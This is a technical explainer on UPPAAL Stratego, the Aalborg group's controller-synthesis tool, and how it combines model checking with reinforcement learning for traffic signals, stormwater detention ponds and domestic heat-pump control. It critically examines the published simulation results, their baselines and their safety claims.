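# Kim Guldstrand Larsen's controller synthesis for traffic signals, stormwater and heating

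## How UPPAAL Stratego computes a controller and what it guarantees

A controller is a program that repeatedly chooses a setting for equipment, such as which traffic light is green or how far a valve is open. Engineers usually write controllers by hand as lists of rules, then test them. In controller synthesis, the engineer instead writes a model of the system and specifies what it must do (never let the pond overflow) and what it should do (keep pollution low), and a computer works out the controller. UPPAAL Stratego ("Stratego" for short) is a controller synthesis tool from Aalborg University in Denmark. It combines model checking, which checks whether any behavior the model allows would break a rule, with reinforcement learning, which improves a controller by trying it many times on the model and keeping the choices that lead to better results, such as less pollution.

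Kim Guldstrand Larsen, a computer scientist at Aalborg University, leads the group behind UPPAAL Stratego. He is best known for UPPAAL, a model checker for systems with strict timing, which his group built with Uppsala University and which now includes Stratego. The group's work on traffic and energy ran largely through DiCyPS, a center Larsen directed for "cyber-physical systems", meaning physical equipment under software control. Innovation Fund Denmark paid DKK 32.5 million for 2015 to 2020, according to Aalborg University. The center's total budget was DKK 75 million, according to LASSO, another of Larsen's projects. Aalborg University's *Opening of DiCyPS; Smart City of the Future* (2015) names the city of Aalborg, the region of Northern Jutland and several Danish companies among the partners. The stormwater work had other backers. In *Learning Safe and Optimal Control Strategies for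 Storm Water Detention Ponds* (2021), Goorden, Larsen and colleagues thank the Danish project CLAIRE and a European Research Council grant.

### Models and strategies

A Stratego model is a set of timed automata with equations attached. A timed automaton is a diagram of states and transitions, with clocks that limit when each transition may happen. Goorden and colleagues introduce the idea with a small storage tank. One automaton models the rain and has the states Dry and Raining. A dry spell lasts 6 to 12 time units and a shower 8 to 12, and each shower has an intensity between 5 and 10 units of volume per time unit. Another automaton models the valve, which the controller may open or close once per time unit and which drains 8 units when open. A differential equation sets the rate of change of the volume in the tank to inflow minus outflow.

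Together these parts make a hybrid Markov decision process, a model with controller choices, random events and quantities that change continuously. Formally it is a tuple (*C*, *U*, *X*, *F*, *δ*):

- *C* is the finite set of modes the controller can choose (valve open, valve closed).
- *U* is the finite set of modes of the environment (dry, raining).
- *X* is the set of continuous variables, such as the volume.
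- *F* gives, for each pair of modes, how those variables change while the pair lasts.
- *δ* gives the probabilities of when the environment changes mode, and to which.

The controller can change its mode only at fixed intervals.

A strategy specifies which settings, possibly several, the controller may choose in each state of the system (both modes and all the values). A strategy is safe if following it keeps the model out of forbidden states, whatever the environment does. The most permissive safe strategy allows as many settings as possible in every state while remaining safe.

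### The four steps

Stratego first drops the probabilities and treats the environment as an opponent that may pick any outcome the model allows. Larsen (2020), in *How can we use AI on Big Data in the Transport Sector*, likewise describes signal control as a game between traffic and control. In the tank example, rain intensity averages 7.5 and an open valve drains 8, so an open valve is enough on average. But the opponent can send rain of intensity 10 for 12 time units, which raises the volume by 24 even with the valve open throughout. To guarantee that it never overflows, the tank must therefore have 24 units of free space at the start of any shower.

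Next comes the most permissive safe strategy of that game. For a game with finitely many states, the computation is a process of elimination. Start with all the states the rule permits. Strike out any state in which every available setting could lead, by some move of the opponent, outside the remaining set. Repeat until nothing more drops out. What is left is the largest set satisfying

Safe = Permitted ∩ { *s* : for some setting *a*, every state reachable from *s* under *a* is in Safe }

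and the strategy allows exactly the settings that keep the system inside it.

Stratego then restores the probabilities and tries to learn a strategy that minimizes the expected value of a chosen quantity over a stated stretch of time. It draws sample runs in which the controller uses only allowed settings, estimates how much each choice will add to that quantity later, revises the strategy and draws again. Because the learner can only pick from what the safe strategy allows, the controller stays safe even if poor learning makes it perform badly. Finally, the user can have Stratego simulate the finished controller many times to estimate averages and probabilities, with confidence intervals.

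The UPPAAL documentation demonstrates the whole sequence with a car following another car. With random driving, the distance fell to 5 meters or less in about 85% of simulated 100-second runs. The safe strategy prevents this but lets the car fall far behind, and the average simulated distance was 138. Learning within the safe strategy reduced that average to 24.

### A driver, a detour and a red light

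*Uppaal Stratego for Intelligent Traffic Lights* (Eriksen, Huang and colleagues, 2017) gives an example small enough to solve by hand. A driver approaching a town can go around it, which takes 20 to 25 minutes, or through it, where there is one traffic light. The trip through takes 5 to 10 minutes if the light is green and 15 to 60 if it is red. All times within a range are equally likely, so the mean times are 22.5 minutes going around, 7.5 going through on green and 37.5 going through on red.

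With a 3/4 chance of green, the mean time through town is 3/4 × 7.5 + 1/4 × 37.5 = 15.0 minutes, and the driver should go through. With a 1/4 chance, the mean is 1/4 × 7.5 + 3/4 × 37.5 = 30.0 minutes, and the driver should go around. The two routes tie at exactly one half. Stratego learned the same choices from sample runs.

We can add a rule that is not in the original example, that the trip must never take more than 25 minutes. The safe strategy then rules out the route through town, because the opponent can turn the light red and stretch the trip to 60 minutes. It does so even when the chance of green is 3/4 and the rule makes the trip 7.5 minutes longer on average, and it would still do so if the chance were 99%.

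Suppose instead that safety enters the learning goal only as a penalty for late arrival. With a 3/4 chance of green, a trip through town exceeds 25 minutes about 19% of the time (1/4 × 35/45). If the penalty is below roughly 39 minutes, the town route still has the lower average time, penalty included, and the learner will rightly choose it. With a 99% chance of green, the penalty would have to exceed about 1,890 minutes to make the town the worse choice, and a late trip would occur only about once in 130 sample runs. So whether the rule holds depends on the size of the penalty and on how often late trips appear in the samples.

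The UPPAAL documentation has a richer version, a trip by bike, car or train with a 60-minute limit:

| Strategy | Arrival within 60 minutes | Mean trip, simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | about 97% | about 28 minutes |
| Safe | certain, by model checking | about 33 minutes |
| Fast, learned without the safe strategy | about 94% | 15.4 minutes |
| Fast, learned within the safe strategy | over 99%, no late run found | 22.4 minutes |

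Simulation alone can show that a result is over 99% likely, but not that it is certain. The guarantee for the strategy in the bottom row comes from the safe strategy, which limits its choices.

### Online synthesis

A real intersection has far too many possible situations for anyone to compute a good strategy for all of them in advance. Online synthesis, also called model-predictive control, instead computes a new strategy at short intervals from the latest sensor readings and uses only its first choice. In the traffic controller of Eriksen and colleagues, the program reads the detectors every 5 to 8 seconds and puts the current queues into the model. During a green phase, it then learns whether to extend the green by 5 seconds or go to yellow, based on the predicted waiting time over the next 90 seconds, called the horizon.

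This makes learning computationally feasible, but safety becomes harder to guarantee. A plan can be safe for 90 seconds yet end in a state that makes a safety violation at second 91 unavoidable. To rule that out, the designer has to restrict the states in which a plan may end, or first compute a safe strategy with no time limit.

### Computed safety and learned safety

Stratego's guarantee applies to the model, so the model must cover what really happens. If roadworks stretch the detour to 40 minutes, a driver who follows the safe strategy exactly still breaks the 25-minute rule. The guarantee depends on the model's ranges being right, but not its probabilities, which the game ignores. Simplifications needed to make the game solvable can also affect whether the guarantee holds in practice. In the car-following example, the safety computation uses whole-number distances updated once a second,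 and the modelers used simulation to compare these with the continuous motion.

A safety guarantee also requires running the safety computation. Stratego can learn a strategy without it, and the result looks much the same. Eriksen and colleagues describe the computation of safe actions as "another feature" of Stratego, which the group had used for cruise control. Their traffic controller learns directly, and its minimum green time holds because the model contains no transition that switches the lights earlier. For a rule such as "the pond must not overflow", which a model cannot enforce just by omitting a transition, it matters a great deal whether Stratego computed a safe strategy or only penalized overflows during learning.

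In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023), Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues tested penalties for unsafe behaviour. In one model, a player must keep a ball bouncing with as few hits as possible. The penalty was 1 for each hit and 1,000 for letting the ball stop bouncing, but the strategy Stratego learned was still unsafe. Across their test cases, higher penalties reduced safety violations but did not guarantee that none would occur.

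For systems with continuous quantities, safety often cannot be computed exactly, because the question of which states such a system can reach is undecidable in general. The group instead computes an approximate shield, a safety filter around a learner. The program divides the state space into a grid, simulates each setting from a few points in every cell, records which cells the runs end up in, and solves the elimination game on the cells. Sampling can miss a transition, so Brorholt and colleagues concede that "hard safety guarantees are out of reach". On a coarse grid, they found an unsafe run with two sample points per dimension, but none in a million runs with four. On a finer grid, their method took 19 minutes, while JuliaReach took 41 hours. JuliaReach overestimates which states the system can reach, so its shield is safe by construction.

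In *Uppaal Coshy*, Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2025) built the method into UPPAAL. They checked each shield with 10,000 simulated runs and saw no violation. For the bouncing ball, however, the 99% confidence interval still allows a failure probability as high as 0.00053 per two-minute run, or about one failure in 63 hours of play. That rate may be acceptable for a ball, but a controller that runs all year needs far more evidence, or a proof.

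Neither paper applies a shield to a stormwater pond, a heating system or a traffic signal, and no one seems to have published such a case by 2026. The closest test cases are a toy water tank with 168 grid cells and an industrial oil pump. Aalborg University's *DKK 30 mill project grant for providing a safety shield* (2021) announced a grant to Larsen for research on shields, with autonomous cars and medical equipment as examples.

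### The HYDAC oil pump

The group had studied the oil pump before, and that study checked the controller more fully. *Automatic Synthesis of Robust and Optimal Controllers*, published by Cassez, Jessen and colleagues in 2009, addresses a control problem from the firm HYDAC. A machine draws oil from a pressurized tank in a 20-second cycle, and a pump refills the tank. The volume must stay between 4.9 and 25.1 liters, and should be kept low within that range to save energy and reduce wear. The pump needs two seconds between switches, and the machine's consumption fluctuates by up to 0.1 liters per second. For two seconds in each cycle the machine uses oil faster than the pump can deliver it, so the controller has to build up a reserve.

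The researchers used a different tool for each job. UPPAAL-TIGA, the game solver that Stratego later used for its safety step, computed the controllers on a simplified model of a single cycle. To extend the result beyond one cycle, they looked for a range of starting volumes from which the controller could always finish the cycle inside a slightly narrower range. Each new cycle then starts where the strategy applies, so the controller can repeat the strategy forever.

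Because the game was a simplification, they then checked a resulting controller in PHAVer, a verification program for continuous systems, with fluctuating consumption and small errors in the volume reading and pump timing. The oil stayed between 4.97 and 11.84 liters for every starting volume the controller covers. After this check, they measured performance with simulations in Simulink, a standard engineering package.

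The best synthesized controller averaged 7.44 liters in simulation, 33% below HYDAC's own "Smart" controller (11.16) and 45% below a simple "Bang-Bang" controller (13.45), which switches the pump on at a low mark and off at a high one. The PHAVer results that Cassez and colleagues published are for a related controller with a wider safety margin. Its mean was only slightly higher, at 7.64 liters, so the reductions for the controller covered by the published proof are about 32% and 43%.

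HYDAC's engineers had also simulated their Smart controller and seen nothing unsafe. Its 400 lines of C were too complicated to translate into PHAVer, so the researchers verified a simplified version with fixed switching times. With fluctuating consumption, that version could break the volume limits after four cycles, although the ten-cycle Simulink run of the Smart controller showed no violation.

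## Stormwater ponds: simulations with a rule against overflow

A stormwater detention pond collects rain from roofs and roads and releases it slowly, so that a downpour does not flood or erode the stream below. Danish authorities usually require a "wet" pond, whose outlet sits above the bottom so that some water always remains. The space above that permanent level stores stormwater. While the water is in the pond, particles sink and take much of the pollution with them. A fixed device in the outlet caps the flow at the rate in the pond's discharge permit. Once the pond is full, any further rain runs into the stream unchecked, which engineers call an emergency overflow.

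The pond's two jobs conflict because a fuller pond gives particles more time to settle but has less room for the next storm. A fixed outlet releases water at the same rate whatever the forecast, but a controller with an adjustable valve could hold water back in dry weather and release it before heavy rain. The Danish water association put the cost of updating the country's stormwater systems at 0.6 to 1.3 billion euros, so utilities have a financial reason to be interested in such controllers.

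### A model of one pond near Aarhus

Goorden and colleagues modeled the Vilhelmsborg Skov pond, south of Aarhus. The volume *V* above the permanent level follows

d*V*/d*t* = *Q*in − *Q*out

with two limits: the level cannot drop below the permanent one, and at 300 cm above it the pond overflows. The inflow comes from a simple model of the neighborhood, where *S* is the depth of rainwater lying on the ground:

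d*S*/d*t* = rain − *kS*, and *Q*in = *kSA*

Here *A* is the area that drains to the pond and *k*, set at 0.25, determines how fast it drains.

The researchers based the forecast on the rain measured on September 5–7, 2019, which fell in five showers. They averaged the intensity of each shower, then let the intensities and the lengths of the wet and dry spells vary by about 10% either way. The first shower, for example, starts between 3:30 and 4:16 a.m. and lasts 27 to 33 minutes.

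The valve has three settings. Medium is 95 liters per second, which is both the permitted discharge and the flow of the fixed outlet used as the baseline. Low is a quarter of that, and high is one and a half times it. The controller may change the setting only once an hour because power at the valve is limited. Each minute adds 1 − *w*/*W* to the sedimentation cost, where *w* is the water's height above the permanent level and *W* is the 300 cm maximum, so a minute adds 1 at the permanent level and 0 at the maximum.

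### Three simulated days

Dividing the reported costs by the 4,320 minutes in three days gives the average water level behind each of them:

| Starting level | Controller | Sedimentation cost, simulated | Average level implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 cm | Fixed outlet | 2026 | 159 cm |
| 100 cm | Learned | 2480 | 128 cm |
| Empty (0 cm) | Fixed outlet | 2945 | 95 cm |
| Empty (0 cm) | Learned | 2409 | 133 cm |

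When the water started at 100 cm, the pond with the fixed outlet overflowed in one of ten plotted runs, late on the second day, and the expected overflow was 1.8 minutes. The learned controller kept the water lower and avoided the overflow in simulation, but its sedimentation cost was 22% higher. When the pond started empty, the learned controller's cost was 18% lower than the fixed outlet's. It spent much of the long dry spell switching between the low and medium settings, so that the pond would be nearly empty just as the next rain was due. When the water started at 150 cm, Stratego found no safe strategy.

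In the result from 100 cm, avoiding overflow depends entirely on the high setting, which releases 142.5 liters per second, 50% more than the permit allows. The fixed outlet in the model already releases 95 liters per second whenever there is stored water to release, so a controller with only the low and medium settings could never get the pond lower than the fixed outlet does. Goorden and colleagues do not discuss whether the authorities would accept the higher release rate.

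The cost is also only a stand-in for pollution. Thomsen's doctoral thesis on Danish ponds, *Quantification of the hydraulic effects of discharge from stormwater detention ponds* (2019), cites earlier work finding that solids settle mainly in the permanent water and that in a well-designed pond the storage space above it matters very little. If so, an 18% lower cost could mean a much smaller reduction in the pollution that reaches the stream.

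### Did the computation rule out overflow?

Goorden and colleagues write of "guaranteeing no emergency overflow" and describe the usual sequence, in which Stratego first computes a safe strategy and then learns within it. In a footnote, however, they say they "integrated" the no-overflow condition with the learning query, which specifies runs that reach the end of the three days with zero overflow time. They mention no simplified pond game like those the group built for car-following and the oil pump.

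Stratego learned from sample runs, with the settings at 40 successful runs and a maximum of 100, and probably never solved a game against the worst possible rain. *Controlling Stormwater Detention Ponds under Partial Observability* (Kim, Nielsen and colleagues, 2022) describes the 2021 method similarly, as learning to minimize a cost that balances pollution against overflow. Three of the four researchers also worked on the 2021 study.

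On that reading, "guarantee" is too strong a word, and the evidence for safety is simulation. For the learned controller, the published evidence from 100 cm is a plot of ten runs without an overflow. At 95% confidence, that result is compatible with an overflow probability as high as 26%. The fixed outlet overflowed in only one run out of ten, so the two plots alone are weak evidence that the learned controller is less likely to overflow.

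The same doubt applies to the failure at 150 cm. Goorden and colleagues conclude that no strategy can prevent an overflow under the forecast, but a safe strategy may still exist, because Stratego learned from at most 100 runs and did not work through the whole game. They suggest that a utility could treat such a failure as a flood warning, which seems sensible, but someone would first have to find out how often the warning is false.

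### Too little rain to fill the pond

The printed inputs do not fit the results. The five showers total about 5.4 mm of rain, which is about 32 cubic meters of water on the stated catchment of 0.59 hectares. Raising the water level in a pond of 5,572 square meters from 100 to 300 cm takes about 11,100 cubic meters.

Part of the gap is probably a unit error. Thomsen studied a pond in Aarhus with the same permit of 95 liters per second and a catchment of 59 hectares. She identifies the pond by its stream, Hovedgrøften, so it is an inference that the two ponds are the same, but Goorden and colleagues took their pond data from an article by Thomsen. The permit is also typical for a catchment of 59 hectares. Danish authorities have long tended to allow 1 to 2 liters per second per hectare, and 95 liters per second is 1.6 per hectare on 59 hectares, compared with 161 on 0.59 hectares.

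Even 59 hectares would yield only about 3,200 cubic meters of water, enough to raise the pond by 57 cm with the outlet shut. With that inflow, the pond could not overflow from a starting level of 100 cm or 150 cm, whatever the controller did. For the pond to overflow when it did in the fixed-outlet simulation, roughly 26,500 cubic meters must have flowed in, about eight times as much. The reason for this remaining eightfold difference is unclear. The model files are public, so running them with the printed values might explain it.

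The comparison between the two controllers may still hold for the pond and rain that Stratego simulated, but it is not evidence that the real pond came close to overflowing in those three days or that its fixed outlet needs replacing.

### New forecasts every few minutes

A strategy computed once for three days soon goes out of date because the forecast changes. The journal version, *Optimal Control Strategies for Stormwater Detention Ponds* (2024), therefore adds online synthesis. It also replaces the safety rule against overflow with the goal of minimizing how long the pond overflows.

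All the gains are simulated and measured against a fixed outlet. With strategies computed in advance, sedimentation improved by 26% in a scenario with little rain. In a heavy-rain scenario, the probability of overflow fell from between 10% and 19% to below 5%, but sedimentation got 7% worse. The reduction is useful, though an overflow could still occur in nearly one such period out of 20. Online synthesis improved both measures in one heavy-rain scenario, with 95% less overflow time and 29% better sedimentation.

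Online synthesis needs software to pass data between the Stratego model and a simulator or the physical system. Goorden, Jensen and colleagues present a Python framework for this in *STOMPC*, developed partly within CLAIRE. It writes each new reading, such as the water level, into the model and sends back the chosen setting.

For ponds, Larsen and his colleagues connected their controller synthesis tool to EPA-SWMM, a rainfall and runoff simulator that drainage engineers have used for decades. The controller chooses a valve setting every 15 minutes and looks 48 hours ahead. Using a separate simulator is a better test than running the controller on a copy of its own model, though SWMM's accuracy is also limited by the quality of the pond data.

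The STOMPC paper says the pond controller "increased the control performance by 22%" and cites the 2021 study. The only 22% in that study is the rise in sedimentation cost when the pond starts at 100 cm. Perhaps the figure comes from the empty start with the comparison reversed, since 2945 is also 22% more than 2409. Either way, we can't use it to judge the setup with SWMM.

### Faulty level readings

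All of these controllers depend on knowing the water level. In their 2022 pilot, Kim and colleagues added random errors to the level reading and had Stratego learn from the noisy values. Simulated cost rose steadily with the size of the errors:

| Standard deviation of the error | Simulated cost |
|---|---|
| None | 3074 ± 9 |
| 5 | 3190 ± 37 |
| 10 | 3323 ± 82 |
| 15 | 3575 ± 138 |

At the highest noise level, the increase is 16%. If the unit is centimeters, as in the pond model, an error of 15 is large. The pressure sensors in Thomsen's ponds had a resolution of 1 mm, though drift or clogging can cause much larger errors. The pilot gives only total cost, so the effect of bad readings on overflow, which matters more, is still unknown. In *Controlling stormwater detention ponds under partial observability*, Kim, Goorden and colleagues (2024) extended the analysis to online synthesis and suggested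 using it to weigh a sensor's price against its accuracy.

### Three ponds on one stream

Ponds that empty into the same stream can together flood it even when each stays within its own limits. In *Compositional Control Synthesis for Water Management System*, Kim, Larsen and colleagues simulated three ponds along the Giber Å, a 12-kilometer stream near Aarhus, during 12 hours of intense rain in September 2019. Every hour, the controllers received new water levels and a six-hour forecast, and set each outlet to open, half open or closed. The learning method penalized overflow heavily, with an example weight of 10,000.

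They compared three ways of controlling the ponds. A central controller observes the whole system and sets all three outlets. Separate controllers each observe their own pond and the stream, and ignore the other ponds. In what they call compositional control, each pond also has its own controller, but its training takes the others' latest strategies into account.

| Control | Pond overflow (m³) | Stream overflow (m³) | Computing time, 1,000 runs (minutes) |
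|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 0 | 0 | 955 |
| Compositional | 0 | 0 | 503 |
| Separate | 6,019 | 0 | 379 |
| Outlets fixed fully open | 0 | 12,690 | none |
| Outlets fixed half open | 3,826 | 9,443 | none |

Compositional control matched the central controller on overflow in about half the computing time, but its total sedimentation cost across the ponds was 12% higher. The separate controllers had by far the lowest sedimentation cost, but this is an artifact of the formula, which assigns zero cost to a full pond, even one that is overflowing. The sedimentation figures in any of these studies can therefore be misleading without the overflow figures.

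The result covers a single storm, and the baselines are outlets fixed in one position, which may do worse than the ponds' real outlets. Computing time could also be a problem. If the times cover all 12 hourly rounds, compositional control needs about 42 minutes per round, while central control needs about 80, which is too long for a controller that must decide every hour. With 10,000 runs per round, even compositional control would take about four hours.

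The group has since worked on sewers too. *MPC combined Reinforcement Learning for minimizing CSO* (2024) is a set of Stratego and SWMM models, with historical weather data, for a stormwater tunnel in Denmark. The models are meant to help reduce combined sewer overflows, in which rain mixed with sewage spills into open water. The code repository is named "hofor", which is also the name of Copenhagen's water utility.

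### Permits, batteries and missing measurements

All the pond results above come from simulation. The closest to a field installation is a pond in Vejle, which did not use Stratego. Thomsen and the local utility fitted the outlet valve with a battery-powered motor and a small computer that calculated the flow from the valve position and the water level. She used the setup to release chosen amounts of water and measured how much sediment moved in the stream.

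She then compared five hand-designed discharge strategies in a simulation based on three and a half years of rain and stream data. The best strategy overall used a two-hour rain forecast and protected the stream without needing a larger pond. However, the forecast was perfect because she used the rain that had actually fallen.

The water utilities of Aarhus (Aarhus Vand), Vejle and Randers supplied the ponds for that project and, with their municipalities, paid for permanent measuring equipment. One objection raised at workshops with utilities and municipalities was that if a controlled pond needs mains power and perhaps an internet connection, the expense may cancel out the savings from building a smaller pond. In response, Thomsen and her partners started work with the manufacturer Mosbaek on an adjustable outlet that runs on batteries or solar energy.

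Goorden and colleagues say this kind of hardware makes active control possible, and their limit of one valve change an hour suits it. STOMPC's 15-minute period allows four times as many changes. Online synthesis also needs fresh forecasts and somewhere to run the learning, which brings back the need for a data connection.

Discharge permits are a harder obstacle, because most set one maximum flow for all conditions. Thomsen argues for rules that allow more discharge when the stream is low and less when it is high, which a controller could make good use of. Her measurements in Vejle illustrate the problem with a fixed limit, because coarser sediment began to move when the stream reached about 28 liters per second, and the permit lets the pond alone release 80.

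Fixed outlets also release less than their permits allow. At the four ponds that Thomsen monitored, the flow never exceeded 75% of the permitted maximum, because a passive outlet approaches its full rate only when the pond is nearly full. The simulated baseline of a constant 95 liters per second therefore empties the pond faster than the real outlet would. Compared with the real outlet, a learned controller might reduce overflow more and improve sedimentation less than the simulations suggest.

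Checking this requires water-level records, which Goorden and colleagues call scarce. Permits rarely require utilities to monitor their ponds. But Thomsen logged the level of the Hovedgrøften pond, generally every 10 minutes, from December 2016 to December 2019. If Hovedgrøften is the Vilhelmsborg Skov pond, her record should cover the three September days that the 2021 study simulated.

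## Heating: controllers tested on models of real buildings

Most floor-heating systems use some form of bang-bang control, which opens a room's hot-water valve when the room is colder than its target and closes it when the room is warm enough. Floors respond slowly, so the room temperature tends to overshoot the target. The controller also ignores heat passing between rooms, the weather forecast and the price of electricity, which in Denmark changes hourly and is known a day ahead.

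### Eleven valves in one house

In 2016, Larsen's group studied a family house with 11 heated rooms and a bang-bang controller from the Danish company Seluxit. When too many valves were open, water circulated only through the shortest pipes and didn't reach the living room, which had the longest. Some pipes also warmed other rooms they passed through, and no sensors showed which doors were open.

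Every 15 minutes, the controller chooses among 2¹¹ = 2,048 combinations of open and closed valves. Over two intervals there are about 4.2 million sequences, and over three about 8.6 billion. Trying every combination for one interval took over 170 seconds, so trying every sequence for two would take about four days.

The group used online synthesis with a 45-minute horizon, learning from sample runs instead of searching exhaustively. This did not find good enough strategies for 11 valves, so they split the house into parts with five and six valves. Stratego learns settings for the first five while a bang-bang rule runs the other six. It then keeps that strategy fixed and learns settings for the other six. Each step involves only 32 or 64 combinations of valve settings. The two parts share the limited water pressure in proportion to how far each is from its targets. As with the three ponds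 on one stream, the combined strategy is not guaranteed to be the best.

In simulation, the split controller kept the rooms about as comfortable as the exhaustive one-interval search did and needed roughly a tenth of the computing time. On a spring day it closed the valves earlier than the other controllers because it used the forecast of a warm afternoon.

In *Toolchain for User-Centered Intelligent Floor Heating Control*, Agesen, Larsen and colleagues then connected Stratego to Seluxit's equipment. Their demonstrator had a real gateway and relay box, and Stratego could move a real valve, but the room temperatures were simulated and no house was heated.

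In simulations with winter weather from five cities, the synthesized controller reduced discomfort by 37% to 52% and hot-water use by 2% to 12% compared with Seluxit's bang-bang controller. Discomfort is the squared gap between actual and target temperature, added up over time, so the 43% reduction with Aalborg's weather means the typical gap shrank by about 24%.

The test also favored a controller that can plan. The kitchen's target, for example, jumped from 18 to 21°C at 7 a.m., and bang-bang control starts heating only then. A simple timer that started the heating earlier might have achieved some of the planning controller's gains. Those gains hardly changed, however, when Agesen and colleagues altered the model's heat-exchange constants by up to 20%. If a new strategy arrives late, the system falls back on bang-bang control.

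### Fitting a model of a house

The 2016 controllers optimized only for comfort. The cost of heating with a heat pump also depends on when the pump runs. In 2022, Hasrat, Jensen and colleagues added cost to the goal in *End-to-End Heat-Pump Control Using Continuous Time Stochastic Modelling and Uppaal Stratego*. They also tackled the practical problem that nobody knows a house's thermal properties in advance.

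They describe each room with three temperatures:

d*T*room/d*t* = *k*₁(*T*floor − *T*room) + *k*₂(*T*walls − *T*room) + *k*₃ · sunshine

d*T*floor/d*t* = *k*₄(*T*room − *T*floor) + *k*₅ · flow · (*T*water − *T*floor)

d*T*walls/d*t* = *k*₆(*T*room − *T*walls) + *k*₇(*T*outdoor − *T*walls) + heat from other rooms

CTSM-R, a program from the Technical University of Denmark, finds the model constants that make the recorded room temperatures most likely. Sensors do not measure the floor and wall temperatures, so the controller has to estimate them by running the model forward. Fitting the rooms one at a time took under seven minutes each, and the fitting is meant to be repeated as the house and its use change.

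The test house was a virtual version of a four-room, 150-square-meter house from the Danish research project OPSYS. CTSM-R fitted a model to five days of output from a detailed simulator, not sensor data, and the tests used this model in place of the house. Its temperatures were usually within 0.5°C of the simulator's, except in the living room, where cooking added heat that the equations leave out. In *OPSYS 2.0*, the Danish Technological Institute planned tests in a laboratory rig and a few family houses, but the Stratego results all come from the virtual house.

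### The trade-off between cost and comfort

Every 15 minutes, the learned controller sets the heat pump to one of 11 power levels. Stratego minimizes

∫ [(1 − *W*) · *N* · cost + *W* · discomfort] d*t*

over the next 12 hours. *W* is the weight on comfort, from 0 to 1, and *N* puts money and temperature on a comparable scale. Discomfort is now the square root of the summed squared gaps. Computing a strategy takes up to 15 minutes on one processor core, and the controller then uses it for six hours.

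Hasrat, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *A toolchain for domestic heat-pump control using Uppaal Stratego*, extended the tests from one week to four. These are the results for the coldest week, in February, compared with a bang-bang controller that runs the pump at full power whenever any room is below 22°C:

| Weight on comfort | Cost, simulated | Discomfort, simulated (bang-bang = 1) |
|---|---|---|
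| 0.1 | 57% lower | 9.94 |
| 0.2 | 42% lower | 2.51 |
| 0.4 | 33% lower | 0.99 |
| 0.6 | 26% lower | 0.70 |
| 1.0 | 14% lower | 0.65 |

Cost and discomfort form a trade-off curve, and a household can choose its point on it. The 2022 study's main result was up to 33% lower cost at similar comfort, which is the point at 0.4.

Over the four weeks, the simulated saving at similar or better comfort averaged 39%. It was 33% for an older pump that can only switch on and off. Two changes to the target raised the saving further. A target band, which does not penalize deviations of up to 0.5°C, gave 46%. Setbacks, which lower the target to 19°C at night and while the residents are out, gave 49%.

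### How much comes from a weak baseline?

In the bottom row of the table, the price of electricity has no weight, but the bill is still 14% lower than with bang-bang control. In the other three weeks, the same setting lowered the bill by 14% to 19%. So a good part of the saving doesn't come from using electricity when it is cheap. It probably comes from avoiding overshoot, since Hasrat and colleagues suspect that the bang-bang controller repeatedly overheats the rooms.

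They also tested Stratego against a tougher baseline, weather-compensated control, an industry standard that makes the heating water hotter as the weather gets colder. In simulations with a comfort weight of 0.6, Stratego saved 8% to 26% against this controller and improved comfort by 1% to 16%. The choice of baseline mattered most in the mild April week, when Stratego, with the same comfort weight, saved 36% against bang-bang control but only 8% against weather compensation. In the three colder weeks, it saved 26% to 31% against bang-bang and 23% to 26% against weather compensation.

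The extra savings from the target band and setbacks come largely from supplying less heat. The bang-bang controller was set to 22°C around the clock, although an ordinary programmable thermostat can also turn the heat down at night. The simulations combined 2018 weather with electricity prices from autumn 2022, after prices had surged. With steadier prices, shifting consumption would save less.

### Adding a hot-water tank

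A buffer tank lets the pump heat water while electricity is cheap and store it for later. In *Modelling of Hot Water Buffer Tank and Mixing Loop*, Hasrat, Jensen and colleagues simulated such a tank in the same house over a week in April. A 75-liter tank on its own generally did not help. When comfort was weighted heavily, Stratego filled the tank with very hot water in advance, and the rooms overheated once their thermostats opened.

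A mixing loop, which blends cooler return water into the supply, solved most of that problem, but the system still needed a bigger tank to consistently beat Stratego without a tank. With a 1,000-liter tank and equal weights on cost and comfort, cost fell from 60% to 48% of the bang-bang controller's, and discomfort fell from 51% to 44%. Hasrat and colleagues report a 12% saving, measured as a share of the bang-bang controller's cost, but the saving relative to Stratego without a tank is 20%. Whether that justifies adding a tank depends on the tank's price, which the comparison leaves out.

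### Six apartments with real sensor data

In the 2025 study *Towards Model-Driven Heat Pump Control in a Multi-Story Building*, Hasrat, Andersen and colleagues used measurements from an occupied apartment building in Northern Denmark. They modeled one staircase of the three-story building, which was built around 1950 and renovated to a low-energy standard in 2012–2013. The six apartments on that staircase share a ground-source heat pump, a 200-liter tank and a mixing loop.

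Every five minutes for a year, sensors recorded the temperature and target temperature in each room, and the heating power, water flow and water temperatures in each apartment. Rooms within an apartment were usually about equally warm, so the researchers treated each apartment as a single room with an averaged target. This kept the model small enough for Stratego to learn on.

They fitted the model to three weeks of data from March 2022. Over those same weeks its average error was 0.31°C, though it missed nearly half of the temperature peaks, which came on sunny afternoons. The model leaves out wind, and its errors were largest in the apartments most exposed to it.

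The researchers then compared the model with measurements from the rest of the year, without refitting it. They counted a weekly average error above 1°C as too large. The error exceeded that limit after six weeks for apartment 5 and after seven weeks for apartment 6, but not until the following February for apartment 1. The likely causes are the change of season and residents opening windows or adjusting their thermostats. Hasrat and colleagues therefore recommend refitting the model every six weeks, which takes about ten minutes per apartment.

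### Where the 43% comes from

The baseline was the building's own weather-compensated control, which supplies water at 40°C when it is −12°C outside and at 33.7°C when it is 17°C. With a comfort weight of 0.6, where discomfort was about equal, the results for January 9–15, 2023 were:

| Controller | Heat-pump energy (kWh) | Cost (DKK) | Average price paid (DKK/kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bang-bang | 511.8 | 224.2 | 0.44 |
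| Weather-compensated | 487.5 | 217.5 | 0.45 |
| Learned | 335.5 | 124.0 | 0.37 |

The learned controller's simulated cost was 43% below the simulated cost of weather compensation. Stratego did not control the building's heat pump.

Heating during cheap hours accounts for only about a quarter of the saving (11.8 of the 43 percentage points). The rest comes from using 31% less energy, which is surprising because keeping a home equally warm normally takes about the same amount of heat. Hasrat and colleagues credit the forecasts, the range of power levels and the mixing loop. But a degree too warm adds as much to the discomfort score as a degree too cold, so two controllers can score the same while keeping rooms at different temperatures. Hasrat and colleagues do not report average room temperatures for the week.

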